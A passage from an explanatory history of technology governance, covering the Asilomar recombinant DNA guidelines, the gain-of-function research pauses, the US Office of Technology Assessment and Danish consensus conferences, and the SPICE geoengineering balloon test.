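NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the next day and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and three of biological containment (Talbot, 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). They assigned a combination to each kind of experiment and prohibited a few kinds.

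According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the guidelines clearly needed revising within six months. But NIH had not included a procedure for revising them, and they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the research expanded. Environmental law required a long impact statement. In May 1977, opponents filed two lawsuits. One sought to stop all recombinant DNA research, and the other sought to block an experiment designed to measure its risks. A court refused to block the experiment in March 1978.

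Several kinds of evidence justified relaxing the rules. In June 1977 specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Much of this was already known. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted experts on infection sooner, and one working group at Asilomar had already made similar calculations, which the participants had no time to absorb. Part of the information problem was that researchers in one field hadn't learned what experts in another could have told them.

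Other knowledge did require doing the research. Recombinant DNA experiments helped biologists discover that animal genes contain interruptions. Bacteria cannot remove these, so a fragment of animal DNA in a bacterium is less likely to yield a working protein than people had feared in 1975. NIH also paid for experiments to assess the risks, under a plan it issued in 1979. Talbot reports that by 1983, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard.

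A clean record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen, and the Falmouth finding concerned only one strain, K-12. But *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that about 80 per cent of studies used K-12, so the finding was enough to free most of the field from restrictions.

The December 1978 revision lowered many containment levels and exempted the experiments that seemed safest. It also let anyone propose further changes. NIH would publish each proposal for comment at least 30 days before an open committee meeting, and the NIH director would decide after the committee voted. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. It lowered the requirements for most work with E. coli K-12 in January 1980 and exempted that work in July 1981.

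David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, proposed with Allan Campbell in 1981 that the guidelines become a voluntary code. In February 1982, the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a simpler version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the committee, estimated in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the guidelines had set the research back by two or three years at most. He thought the main fault was the lack of a procedure for revising the rules, more than the strictness of the first version. His estimate is that of a participant, and it leaves out money spent on precautions that soon became unnecessary. *Asilomar across the Atlantic* (2025) recounts how European biologists built a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg that became obsolete when governments relaxed the rules.

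### A city imposes its own pause

In the summer of 1976, just as NIH issued its guidelines, Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research the guidelines allowed. Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in a crowded part of the city. Some of its own biologists objected, a local newspaper ran the story, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting the university, called hearings.

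Accounts of the moratorium differ on its length and scope. Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) describes a three-month halt to all recombinant DNA work, while Talbot describes a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research only. Time's *Doomsday* also describes a halt to P3 work, which Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to at the council's request.

The council appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with some additions, and the council agreed the following month. The council's ordinance banned P4 work and set up a city committee to oversee the universities. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the ordinance could also bind private companies,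 because it rested on the city's public-health powers.

Some researchers took their work elsewhere. Harvard biologists borrowed space at MIT or at Cold Spring Harbor in New York until their own laboratory was ready. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who helped found Biogen, did important cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological-warfare laboratory, because he feared delay. In California, Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville because it expected Berkeley to pass rules.

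But some companies also chose places that had rules. When Biogen chose an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring cities remained unpredictable. They also helped restore the Cambridge ordinance after the city accidentally repealed it. Scheffler concludes that stable local regulation helped the industry grow around Boston. Biogen also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, which might alone explain its choice. The Genetics Institute provides better evidence, because it first tried a building near Harvard in Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up when residents objected and officials considered a ban. After a period in Boston, it settled in Cambridge in 1982.

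### Asilomar as a model

Historians have argued for decades about whether Asilomar should be copied. In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met there for the 1975 meeting's fiftieth anniversary, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, described three competing accounts of the original meeting to them. The accounts are that scientists governed themselves responsibly, that they disrupted their own work for nothing, and that an elite protected itself from outside regulation.

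What the organisers excluded is good evidence for the third account. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of biological warfare, even though he called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for it. A working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. Berg and Baltimore resisted, and the conference agreed only that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

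The ethics of altering human genes was also off the agenda. The campaign group GMWatch (2025) quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the conference focused "on the means, not the ends". Members of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter asking for the public to take part in the decision. Brenner later said that most people read it and threw it away.

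Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is this approach of scientists taking charge of governing themselves, rather than the specific rules it produced. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the meeting as a performance in which scientists announced their own restraint in front of witnesses before anyone else could impose it. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) reports public policy professor Shobita Parthasarathy's suggestion that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take the public's concerns about new technologies seriously, particularly outside rich countries.

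Walters offers the fullest defence, arguing that caution was sensible because nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, even though the danger turned out to be small. Walters adds that raising the alarm before anyone was hurt gave the public reason to trust scientists later, and that the NIH committee did its work in public. That last point is true, but the openness owed little to the conference. Fredrickson insisted on it, and many of the scientists resented it. When the committee finished its draft guidelines in December 1975, its chairman telephoned Fredrickson and came back with his shoulders drooping. "He wants to have a public hearing on them," he told the others.

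Leaving out weapons is easier to defend. A 1972 treaty already banned biological weapons, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that it came into force a month after Asilomar. An arms-control official told Baltimore that the treaty also covered new weapons. In 1982, NIH's committee decided against adding a weapons ban to its guidelines, citing the same reason. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and continued its weapons program anyway, so a statement from 150 biologists is unlikely to have stopped it. The absence of the public mattered more, since within eighteen months the same dispute had broken out in Cambridge, with less goodwill on either side.

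### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. Most of it is uncontroversial. The disputed experiments may make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, and are done to learn what natural viruses could become. In 2011 news emerged that laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets. Influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 and kept it for a year. In the summer of 2014, safety lapses at US federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, revived the argument over this research.

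On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would fund no new projects that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The White House also asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The 2023 open letter on pausing AI cited this pause as one of its precedents.

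NIH first identified 18 affected projects at 14 institutions and later put the total at 21. Tests of naturally occurring viruses could still be funded unless researchers expected them to make the viruses more dangerous. Agencies could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH exempted ten of the 21 projects, five on influenza and five on MERS, and these resumed while the pause was still in force. Some MERS researchers had argued that they needed the work to develop animals for testing treatments. The first announcement had evidently covered some research that officials on reflection did not want to stop.

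During the pause, the government commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to study the research's risks and benefits. The firm's analysts found too little data on laboratory accidents and human error to calculate reliable absolute risks, so their 2016 report mostly compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural ones. That May, the government's biosecurity advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

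The pause continued after that finding. In January 2017 the White House told agencies what kind of review they must adopt before they could resume funding. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted one on 19 December 2017. NIH lifted the pause the same day, nineteen months after the board gave its advice.

### A framework, a new policy and another halt

Under the 2017 framework, a panel in the department had to review proposals likely to create or use enhanced versions of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the next five years. Supporters could argue that dangerous proposals were rare, and critics that the definition missed most of them. The covid-19 pandemic, and the dispute over whether its virus came from a laboratory, strengthened the critics' position.

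In 2023 the biosecurity board recommended that oversight cover more pathogens. The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order told agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and in others without adequate oversight. It also told them to suspend such research at home until the White House produced a new policy, due within 120 days. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years.

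The suspension covered far more than the three viruses covered by the 2014 pause, because the order's definition could apply to any infectious agent or toxin. NIH asked researchers to check their own grants, and in July 2025 it suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The government missed the September 2025 deadline for the new policy.

### What gives a pause a workable end

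Berg's committee had no legal power, and it succeeded partly because few people could do the experiments. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that the "very tiny number" of researchers in 1975 made control possible, and that cheap, widely available tools now make a second Asilomar hard to imagine. From 1976 the government had stronger control, because it paid for most American recombinant DNA research and could withdraw the money. It relied on its control of funding again in 2014. Both times, it could not stop privately funded work or laboratories abroad that had their own money. The 2025 order addressed part of this gap by cutting off funding for some foreign research and asking for a strategy on work without federal funding.

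The two pauses also had different kinds of boundaries. The Berg letter defined the experiments it covered mostly by their ingredients, so a biologist could usually tell from the DNA involved whether to stop. Even so, *Nature* accidentally dropped a word from its version, and a British bacteriologist read it as a ban on his long-standing research. The 2014 pause depended on what a project could be expected to produce. Applying that test requires a forecast, and people lack good forecasts early in a technology's life, so one result was a long process of exemptions.

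A pause can also prevent scientists from learning what they need to know to end it. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who was at Asilomar, wondered how anyone could find out whether the danger was real "without experimenting". The Berg committee largely avoided this problem by deferring only two types of experiment and allowing the pause to end if scientists found a way to contain the hazard, even if they couldn't yet measure it. Biologists could work on containment during the pause. In 2014 officials relied mainly on a review of existing evidence, which identified the research that deserved most attention but left the probability of an accident very uncertain.

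The Asilomar conference had a set date, which produced a decision in seven months, but most of the people voting wanted to resume the research. Cambridge's review board also had a defined task, but its members had no research of their own that depended on the decision, and they put their reasons in writing. The Cambridge design is better for a pause that affects the public. However, it depended on a city council willing to act on the board's report within weeks. In 2016, no one was required to act on the biosecurity board's advice by a set date.

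A pause also needs rules to replace it. The Asilomar scale let most research restart under precautions, which was easier to agree on than declaring the research safe. But if nobody can revise the new rules, they become a second, less visible restraint, as NIH's guidelines did until the end of 1978.

The missed deadline of 2025 exposes another gap, which is what happens if officials fail to decide. If research resumes automatically, officials have a reason to finish on time, but opponents of regulation have a reason to delay them. If the halt continues, anyone who dislikes the research can keep it stopped by doing nothing. Collingridge's advice to favour the mistake that is easier to correct supports continuing the halt for experiments that could start a pandemic, since scientists can run a delayed experiment later but cannot recall a virus that has spread. It gives much less support to suspending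 a tuberculosis study on the same terms, because people may die as a result of the delay.

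## Technology assessment offices in the United States and Europe

The people who paused biology research mostly had to look for evidence of the danger after they had stopped. From the 1970s, several governments tried to get such evidence earlier by setting up permanent offices for technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions. If such an office works, it brings forward *K*, the date at which people know enough to justify acting. The best known was the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which grew partly out of a dispute over an airliner.

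### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the federal government to helping industry build a supersonic airliner. Boeing won the design competition three years later, and the government paid most of the development costs.

The sonic boom, one of the airliner's main drawbacks, was easy to study before the airliner existed because any supersonic aircraft creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency had military jets make more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City, and about a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. The airliner's economics also looked poor. Claims that its exhaust would damage the ozone layer were newer and much less certain.

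Congress had trouble finding out what the executive branch knew about the supersonic transport. In 1969 a panel of President Nixon's science advisers, chaired by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the programme. The White House kept the panel's report secret, though Garwin testified against the aircraft as a private citizen. In March 1971 both houses voted to stop the funding, the Senate by 51 to 46. The administration released the report that August, after a lawsuit.

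The vote came early enough to be effective. Boeing hadn't finished either of its two prototypes, no airline depended on the aircraft, and private investors would not pay for it alone. Cancellation still eliminated thousands of jobs and wasted most of the money already spent. The vote also didn't stop Britain and France from putting their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, into service in 1976. Only their two national airlines ever bought it, which suggests that the doubts about the economics were justified.

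### From early warning to answering questions

Emilio Daddario, a Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on science, wanted Congress to be able to spot such problems in advance. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) describes how this idea was narrowed before it became law. Industry critics called it "technology arrestment". Larry Ruff, an economist, told the subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even in hindsight. He proposed charging polluters a fee instead.

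Ruff's alternative, a fee, gives every firm a reason to reduce a harm without anyone having to predict which invention will cause it, but someone has to know about the harm before setting the fee. A fee could have reduced smog once chemists had traced it to exhaust, but not in 1908, when the link was unknown.

Daddario replied that he wanted information, not regulation. Most technical advice in Washington came from agencies that wanted Congress to fund their projects, so his allies increasingly argued that legislators needed experts of their own. Congress accepted this argument, but with conditions. In the House debate of February 1972, supporters promised that the office would make no policy, exercise no control and not even recommend a course of action. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected that the president would appoint too many of the office's governing board, and the House voted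 to fill the board with legislators. It then passed the bill by 256 to 118, and Nixon signed it in October.

### How OTA made a study

The act let the chair of any congressional committee, OTA's board, or OTA's director request a study, but ordinary members of Congress could not. The board had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party.

OTA's board controlled the office's choice of topics from the start. For the first study, the board's chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, wanted to know whether cheaper generic drugs could replace branded ones, because manufacturers and officials had given his subcommittee conflicting evidence. The board was supposed to consult a council of outside experts first, but the council would not meet for another month, and the board went ahead without it. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975. When OTA's second director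 drew up his own list of priorities, the board resented it, and he left after little more than a year.

Once the board had approved a topic, a small team at OTA planned the study and hired contractors with specialist knowledge. An advisory panel brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. Outside specialists then reviewed the draft. The board authorised publication without endorsing the contents. The process commonly took 18 months or more.

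The finished report set out several options with the case for and against each, as promised in 1972. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later observed that many legislators want a trustworthy account of their choices but don't want to be told what to do. Reports without recommendations also gave members of both parties less to attack.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA's annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. It had between 120 and 145 staff for most of its existence, and it produced about 750 reports and papers.

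Relying on requests from committee chairs limited how early OTA could warn anyone. Chairs asked for a study once a technology had become a legislative problem, by which time it often had users, investors and opponents. Daddario had hoped OTA would give warnings before then, but it mostly helped committees understand disputes they were already in.

### The missile defence paper

OTA's best-known controversy was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence against nuclear missiles that President Reagan proposed in 1983 and critics called "Star Wars". The technology for it did not yet exist. OTA commissioned a paper from Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, on the lasers and particle beams that might shoot missiles down from space.

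Carter focused on the first few minutes of flight, before a missile releases its warheads and decoys and multiplies the number of targets. Satellites orbit the Earth, so most would be out of range at any given moment, and the United States would need many times more than it could use at once. The Soviet Union could respond by building missiles that burned out sooner or by attacking the satellites. Carter concluded in 1984 that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to guide national policy.

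The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed its accuracy. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three outside analysts to review it. They praised it and advised him to keep it in print, and he did. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the three were already unsympathetic to missile defence. It accused at least one OTA division of trying to discredit Reagan's plan, although in the same Heritage paper it said OTA's quality controls were as careful as those of other congressional agencies. The administration also accused OTA of exposing defence secrets, but according to Kunkle the charge did not hold up.

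The central forecast has held up well. The programme ended under that name in 1993 without putting a laser weapon in orbit. But Carter was assessing a shield against a huge Soviet attack, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The United States later built ground-based interceptors to stop a few missiles from a smaller country, and his verdict on a perfect shield was little help in judging whether the interceptors were worth having.

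Congress did not adopt the paper's conclusion. It kept funding the research, though with less money than the administration requested, and in 1985 it ordered OTA to study whether a defence system could survive an attack on itself. Budget deficits and arms control also gave legislators reasons to limit funding, so nobody can say how much of the restraint was due to Carter's paper.

This case was well suited to foresight because physics sets the limits on lasers and orbits, and Carter could check those limits before anyone built the system. Social effects are harder to foresee. The Congressional Research Service collected criticisms of OTA, including that it identified social effects inconsistently and missed harms that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact.

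### Closure in 1995

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 promising smaller government, and cutting Congress's own staff was an easy way to begin. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, praised its work but said that other agencies could do it. Some Republicans also thought OTA lent scientific respectability to liberal policies. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that OTA's reports often arrived well after the decisions.

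*In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995) reports that members of both parties on OTA's board tried to save it. Amo Houghton, the board's Republican chairman, proposed cutting OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million and moving the reduced office into the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would damage the service, and Congress closed OTA instead.

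The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) attributes OTA's closure to a lack of demand, because too few members had ever used the office. That fits the rules, which let committee chairs request studies but not newly elected members. Kunkle adds that OTA largely avoided controversy after the missile defence dispute and concentrated on being useful, but that an office that quietly supplies reliable information looks replaceable by another agency.

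### What replaced OTA

Congress first turned to the National Academies, the private scientific bodies that advise the government. Its requests for studies rose from about 22 to 59 in the Congress of 1997–98, but were back to the old level by 2001–02. Academy studies took about as long as OTA's, and contract negotiations could add six to nine months.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, was the more lasting substitute. It published its first technology assessment, on using biometrics at the border, in 2002, and had produced sixteen by April 2020. In 2019 it created a science and technology team of 49, which it planned to expand to as many as 140.

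GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has since examined the effects of generative AI on people and the environment. It found both the benefits and the risks largely unclear, partly because the technology was changing rapidly and partly because developers did not disclose key technical information, including how much energy and water their models used. The lack of disclosure differs from the problem Collingridge described, because developers already have at least part of the missing information. GAO took on technology assessment through instructions in committee reports, without a dedicated statute. OTA's board could subpoena documents, and outside testing of AI models is another way to get such information.

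GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) drew on a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities, and on incidents as recent as June of that year. Its sixteen policy options, which it calls a "menu of alternatives", range from training staff to barring autonomous AI from consequential functions until someone has certified it. That last option would slow adoption in some places but would not limit how fast developers could improve their models. GAO is firmer in its ordinary audits. For example, *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of the Pentagon's AI safeguards, recommends specific actions by a named official.

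Several members of Congress still want to bring back OTA itself. The House approved $6 million for it in 2019, but the final law did not include the money. In October 2026 five representatives, including one Republican, introduced a bill to rebuild it as the Congressional Office of Technology. One of OTA's founders had complained in 1972 that Congress was "flying blind", and the bill's lead sponsor, Mark Takano, used the same phrase in the announcement, U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026).

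*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. The bill does not specify an amount of funding. The two-week limit responds to the complaint that OTA was slow, and might create the demand OTA lacked. But two weeks is only enough to summarise what experts already know. A paper like Carter's, or an assessment of a technology nobody has studied, would take much longer, so the office would need to set aside time for work that no member had requested.

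### Denmark asks the public

Richard Sclove, an American advocate of public participation, argued that OTA's approach hid the value judgments in its analysis. In his view, deciding which effects to study and how much each matters is partly a moral choice, over which experts have no special authority. He pointed to Europe, where some parliamentary offices asked ordinary citizens to make such judgments.

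The Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament set up in the mid-1980s, developed the best-known method, the consensus conference. It borrowed the format from American medical meetings at which panels of doctors judged treatments, and put lay people in the doctors' place. A conference usually went as follows:

1. The Board chose a topic on which politicians would soon have to take a position, and appointed a planning group with a range of views.
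2. It recruited about fourteen volunteers of different ages, occupations, education and home regions, none of whom had a professional stake in the subject.
3. The volunteers spent two weekends with a facilitator, read briefing material, agreed on the questions they wanted answered and helped choose the experts.
4. At the public conference, the experts gave their answers and the panel cross-examined them.
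5. The panel withdrew to write a report, often late into the night, recording what its members agreed on.
6. On the last day the panel presented its report. The experts could correct mistakes of fact but could not change the conclusions. The Board then sent the report to parliament.

The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and farming. The panel opposed public funding for the genetic engineering of animals, and parliament left such projects out of its first national biotechnology programme. After a 1989 conference on treating food with radiation, parliament allowed it only for dried spices.

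Both decisions came while it was still easy to change course, which makes them unusually good examples of early control. It's harder to show that the conferences caused them. Denmark had already passed a strict law on gene technology in 1986, before the first panel met, so many legislators may have agreed with the citizens from the start.

Simon Joss studied the conferences' influence in 1998, using evidence from members of the Danish parliament and from public debate. He found that the conferences were well known and had contributed to political discussion, but were difficult to tie to particular laws. David Guston evaluated the first American version, held near Boston in 1997, where fifteen citizens considered telecommunications and democracy. He used the accounts of people involved to look separately for effects on policy, general thinking, the experts and the panel's own knowledge. He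 found almost no effect on policy, and more evidence that the participants had learned something. The American panel had no parliament waiting for its report, which probably explains part of the difference.

Even in Denmark, the Board's position depended on political support. Parliament ended its regular funding after 2011, and the Board continued as an independent foundation.

### The Netherlands tries to change the design

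A report to parliament, whether experts or citizens write it, can influence a product only if politicians act on it. In the 1980s Dutch researchers and officials developed a more direct approach called constructive technology assessment. It brings users, regulators and other outsiders together with developers while a product is still being designed, so that the outsiders' concerns can affect the design.

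Johan Schot and Arie Rip, two of its leading theorists, described three ways of doing this in *The Past and Future of Constructive Technology Assessment* (1997):

- *Technology forcing.* An authority sets rules like the American exhaust standards of the 1970s.
- *Strategic niche management.* People try out a technology in a protected setting, such as a few electric vehicles in one town, and improve it before general release.
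- *Alignment.* Someone creates regular occasions for developers and the people their product will affect to compare expectations.

The niche is the most interesting of these for the control dilemma because it can limit a technology's spread more than it slows learning. Watching a few users closely can produce a lot of information, and there is little investment to write off if the trial goes badly. But some effects appear only with many users. For example, people can learn much about batteries from a dozen electric cars, though almost nothing about the load that millions would put on the power grid.

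Researchers in NanoNed, a large Dutch nanotechnology programme of the 2000s, used the third method. They spent time in laboratories, interviewed firms and possible users, and wrote scenarios in which a product and people's reactions to it developed together. For example, a chip that tests a drop of blood may work and still fail because doctors do not trust results from tests done at home. The researchers then brought developers, companies and regulators to a workshop to argue about the scenarios.

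These workshops gave researchers the role in controlling technology that Liebert and Schmidt accused Collingridge of overlooking, but they depended on developers volunteering. Evaluators could ask participants what they had learned, but they could rarely show which changes to a product came from a workshop because products go through so many revisions. A company could also attend, learn which objections to expect and improve its marketing instead of its design. Constructive technology assessment later influenced responsible innovation.

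### Influence without power

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson writes that technology assessment and environmental impact assessment have rarely achieved their aim of informing collective decisions about risk in advance. He argues that they have turned to easier questions or declined into procedural requirements.

OTA's history supports the part of Parson's judgment about easier questions, since its board replaced Daddario's early warnings with requests from committees. The part about empty procedure fits impact statements better, such as the long one that delayed revision of the recombinant DNA rules. The generalisation is reasonable, but the evidence is thin, because Parson cites two works on environmental law and neither is a study of OTA or its European counterparts.

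OTA's sympathisers did not claim much more. Vary Coates, who had worked at OTA, wrote in The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* that OTA's reports "occasionally" had a clear and identifiable effect on Congress. Many defenders say such effects are the wrong thing to count. A large European review of technology assessment in 2004 recognised three kinds of effect: greater knowledge, changed attitudes and action. By that standard, a report does some good if it helps opponents argue about the same facts, even if no votes change.

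Better debate is valuable. In the airliner dispute, for example, legislators had to decide without seeing the government's most critical report. But somebody learns something from almost any competent report, so an office that counts learning as success can hardly fail. For the control dilemma, the useful test is whether people acted sooner, or kept a choice open longer, than they would have without the assessment. The Danish decision on animal research and Congress's restraint on missile defence may pass this test, but nobody has shown what would have happened otherwise in either case.

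None of these offices could control how fast a technology advanced. OTA could not stop or delay a project, or even advise Congress to do so, and the Danish Board and the Dutch workshops could only try to persuade. This weakness had some advantages. Companies and agencies are more likely to talk frankly to an assessor who cannot shut them down, and legislators would not have created OTA if they had thought it might take decisions away from them. But every assessment depended on someone else's willingness to act. Congress had been able to stop the supersonic airliner with incomplete information, a year and a half before it created OTA, because it controlled the money.

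## Responsible innovation: a cancelled balloon test and a European research programme

Technology assessment offices could only advise, but research funders can also refuse to fund a project. Around 2010, public funders in Britain and the European Union began to combine assessment with funding and called this responsible innovation. A British research council applied the approach to a plan to fly a balloon from a disused airfield in Norfolk. The European Union then tried to spread the approach through a research programme worth nearly €80 billion.

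### The four parts

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who all worked at British universities, gave the approach its best-known form in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They divided it into four parts:

- *Anticipation.* Researchers and funders think through what a technology might lead to, including effects nobody intends, without claiming to predict what will happen.
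- *Reflection.* They examine their own purposes and assumptions, and accept that other people may see the problem differently.
- *Inclusion.* They bring members of the public and other affected groups into the discussion early.
- *Responsiveness.* They change the work in the light of what they learn.

Without responsiveness, the rest of the framework can produce a report that nobody acts on. Genus and Stirling see responsiveness as a version of Collingridge's correctability. They quote a 2013 book chapter by Owen and others, who wanted responsiveness to influence the "trajectory and pace of innovation". The framework therefore allowed for slowing innovation from the start, but it has no rule for when to do so, by how much or on whose authority.

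### A balloon, a pipe and five conditions

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example by maintaining a haze of fine particles in the stratosphere. The control dilemma is severe here. Small trials cannot show how the whole climate would respond, and Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues warn in *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (2013) that stopping geoengineering while carbon dioxide levels were still high would be unsafe, because temperatures would climb rapidly.

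SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, was a British project to study this proposal. It was mostly computer modelling and laboratory work, but engineers at Cambridge were also studying how to deliver the particles through a 20-kilometre pipe hanging from a giant helium balloon. They wanted to test a one-kilometre version outdoors, pumping about 150 litres of water up the pipe to see how it and the balloon moved in the wind.

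The water could not affect the climate, but opponents objected to what the test might lead to. Campaign groups from several countries wrote to the minister responsible for climate policy, saying the test would distract from cutting emissions and make it look as if Britain was preparing a riskier alternative.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, one of the funders, would release the money for the balloon only if a panel judged that the plan met five criteria set in advance, an arrangement known as a stage gate. Macnaghten chaired the panel, so the 2013 framework paper, which uses SPICE as its main example, is partly an insider's account.

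| Criterion | Position after the panel met in June 2011 |
|---|---|
| The test is safe | Met, on the strength of the team's risk assessment |
| It complies with regulations | Met |
| The team explains its purpose clearly | Team to write a communication plan for people near the site |
| The team describes future uses and keeps them under review | Team to maintain a "living document" on risks, ethics and social effects |
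| The team understands the views of the public and of interested groups | Public dialogue sufficient; team still to consult interested groups |

Pidgeon and colleagues had run the public dialogue. They recruited 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, telling them only that the discussions concerned society's response to climate change. Each group met for a day and a half. The first day covered geoengineering in general. On the second, participants drew up questions about the balloon test and put them to one of the Cambridge engineers.

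Almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were fully comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. Many wanted countries to at least be working on international rules. One thought it wasteful to develop a delivery system before anyone knew whether the particles would work.

That last objection bears directly on the control dilemma. Engineers would have learned from the balloon how a pipe behaves in the wind but nothing about the climate, so the test might have brought geoengineering slightly closer without making its effects easier to foresee. Some of the SPICE team answered that aircraft could already carry particles to the stratosphere, so the balloon would not make anything newly possible.

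A group of 32 people can show which worries arise but not how common they are. The funders had also chosen the question, so participants could say what they thought of this test but had no part in deciding whether Britain should pay for research on solar geoengineering at all.

### Why the balloon never flew

The team had hoped to fly the balloon in October 2011. In late September the council postponed the flight so the team could consult interested groups, and in May 2012 the team cancelled it.

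The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* collects differing explanations from people close to the project. Matt Watson of the University of Bristol, who led SPICE, gave three reasons. First, no international agreements covered such research, and Watson personally felt that even a harmless demonstration was premature, though many colleagues disagreed. Second, there was a dispute over a patent. Third, resolving these issues would take too long, because the results would become less useful as the project neared its end. Hugh Hunt, one of the Cambridge engineers, put more weight on the council, which had still not given permission, and said, "We've had enough of waiting."

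A patent application for the delivery technology predated the SPICE proposal. According to The Conversation, it named two team members, and the funders knew of the possible conflict of interest before they awarded the £1.6 million grant. But Watson said the rest of the team heard the details only a year into the project, and that many members were uncomfortable because they had all agreed not to profit from the results. Hunt replied that engineers routinely patent things, that any income would go to charity, and that it would be worse if an oil company held the rights.

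Pidgeon and colleagues call the patent the main reason for the cancellation. Peter Cox, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, pointed out that the team had never cleared the gate, which was enough on its own to postpone the flight.

The gate stopped the balloon from flying in October 2011. It did not uncover the patent, since none of the five criteria dealt with ownership. But if the council had let the test go ahead on time, the balloon would probably have flown before the patent dispute escalated. The gate delayed the test, and because of that delay, the dispute and the project's fixed end date led to its cancellation. Watson's doubts about international rules also contributed, and nobody can say whether the panel's questions about future uses strengthened them.

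Cancelling the balloon test did little harm to SPICE. The Cambridge engineers tested strings with kites instead, and the rest of the project continued. John Shepherd, who had chaired a Royal Society review of geoengineering, called the balloon an "optional extra". Because so little was lost by stopping, SPICE is weak evidence on whether a gate would stop people with a great deal of money at stake.

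### Later experiments in the open air

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) aimed to study the particles themselves. Its scientists planned to release up to about two kilograms of material, such as powdered chalk, about 20 kilometres up and fly instruments back through the plume. Private donors supplied much of the money, so no public funder could block the project. In 2019 Harvard set up an outside advisory committee for it.

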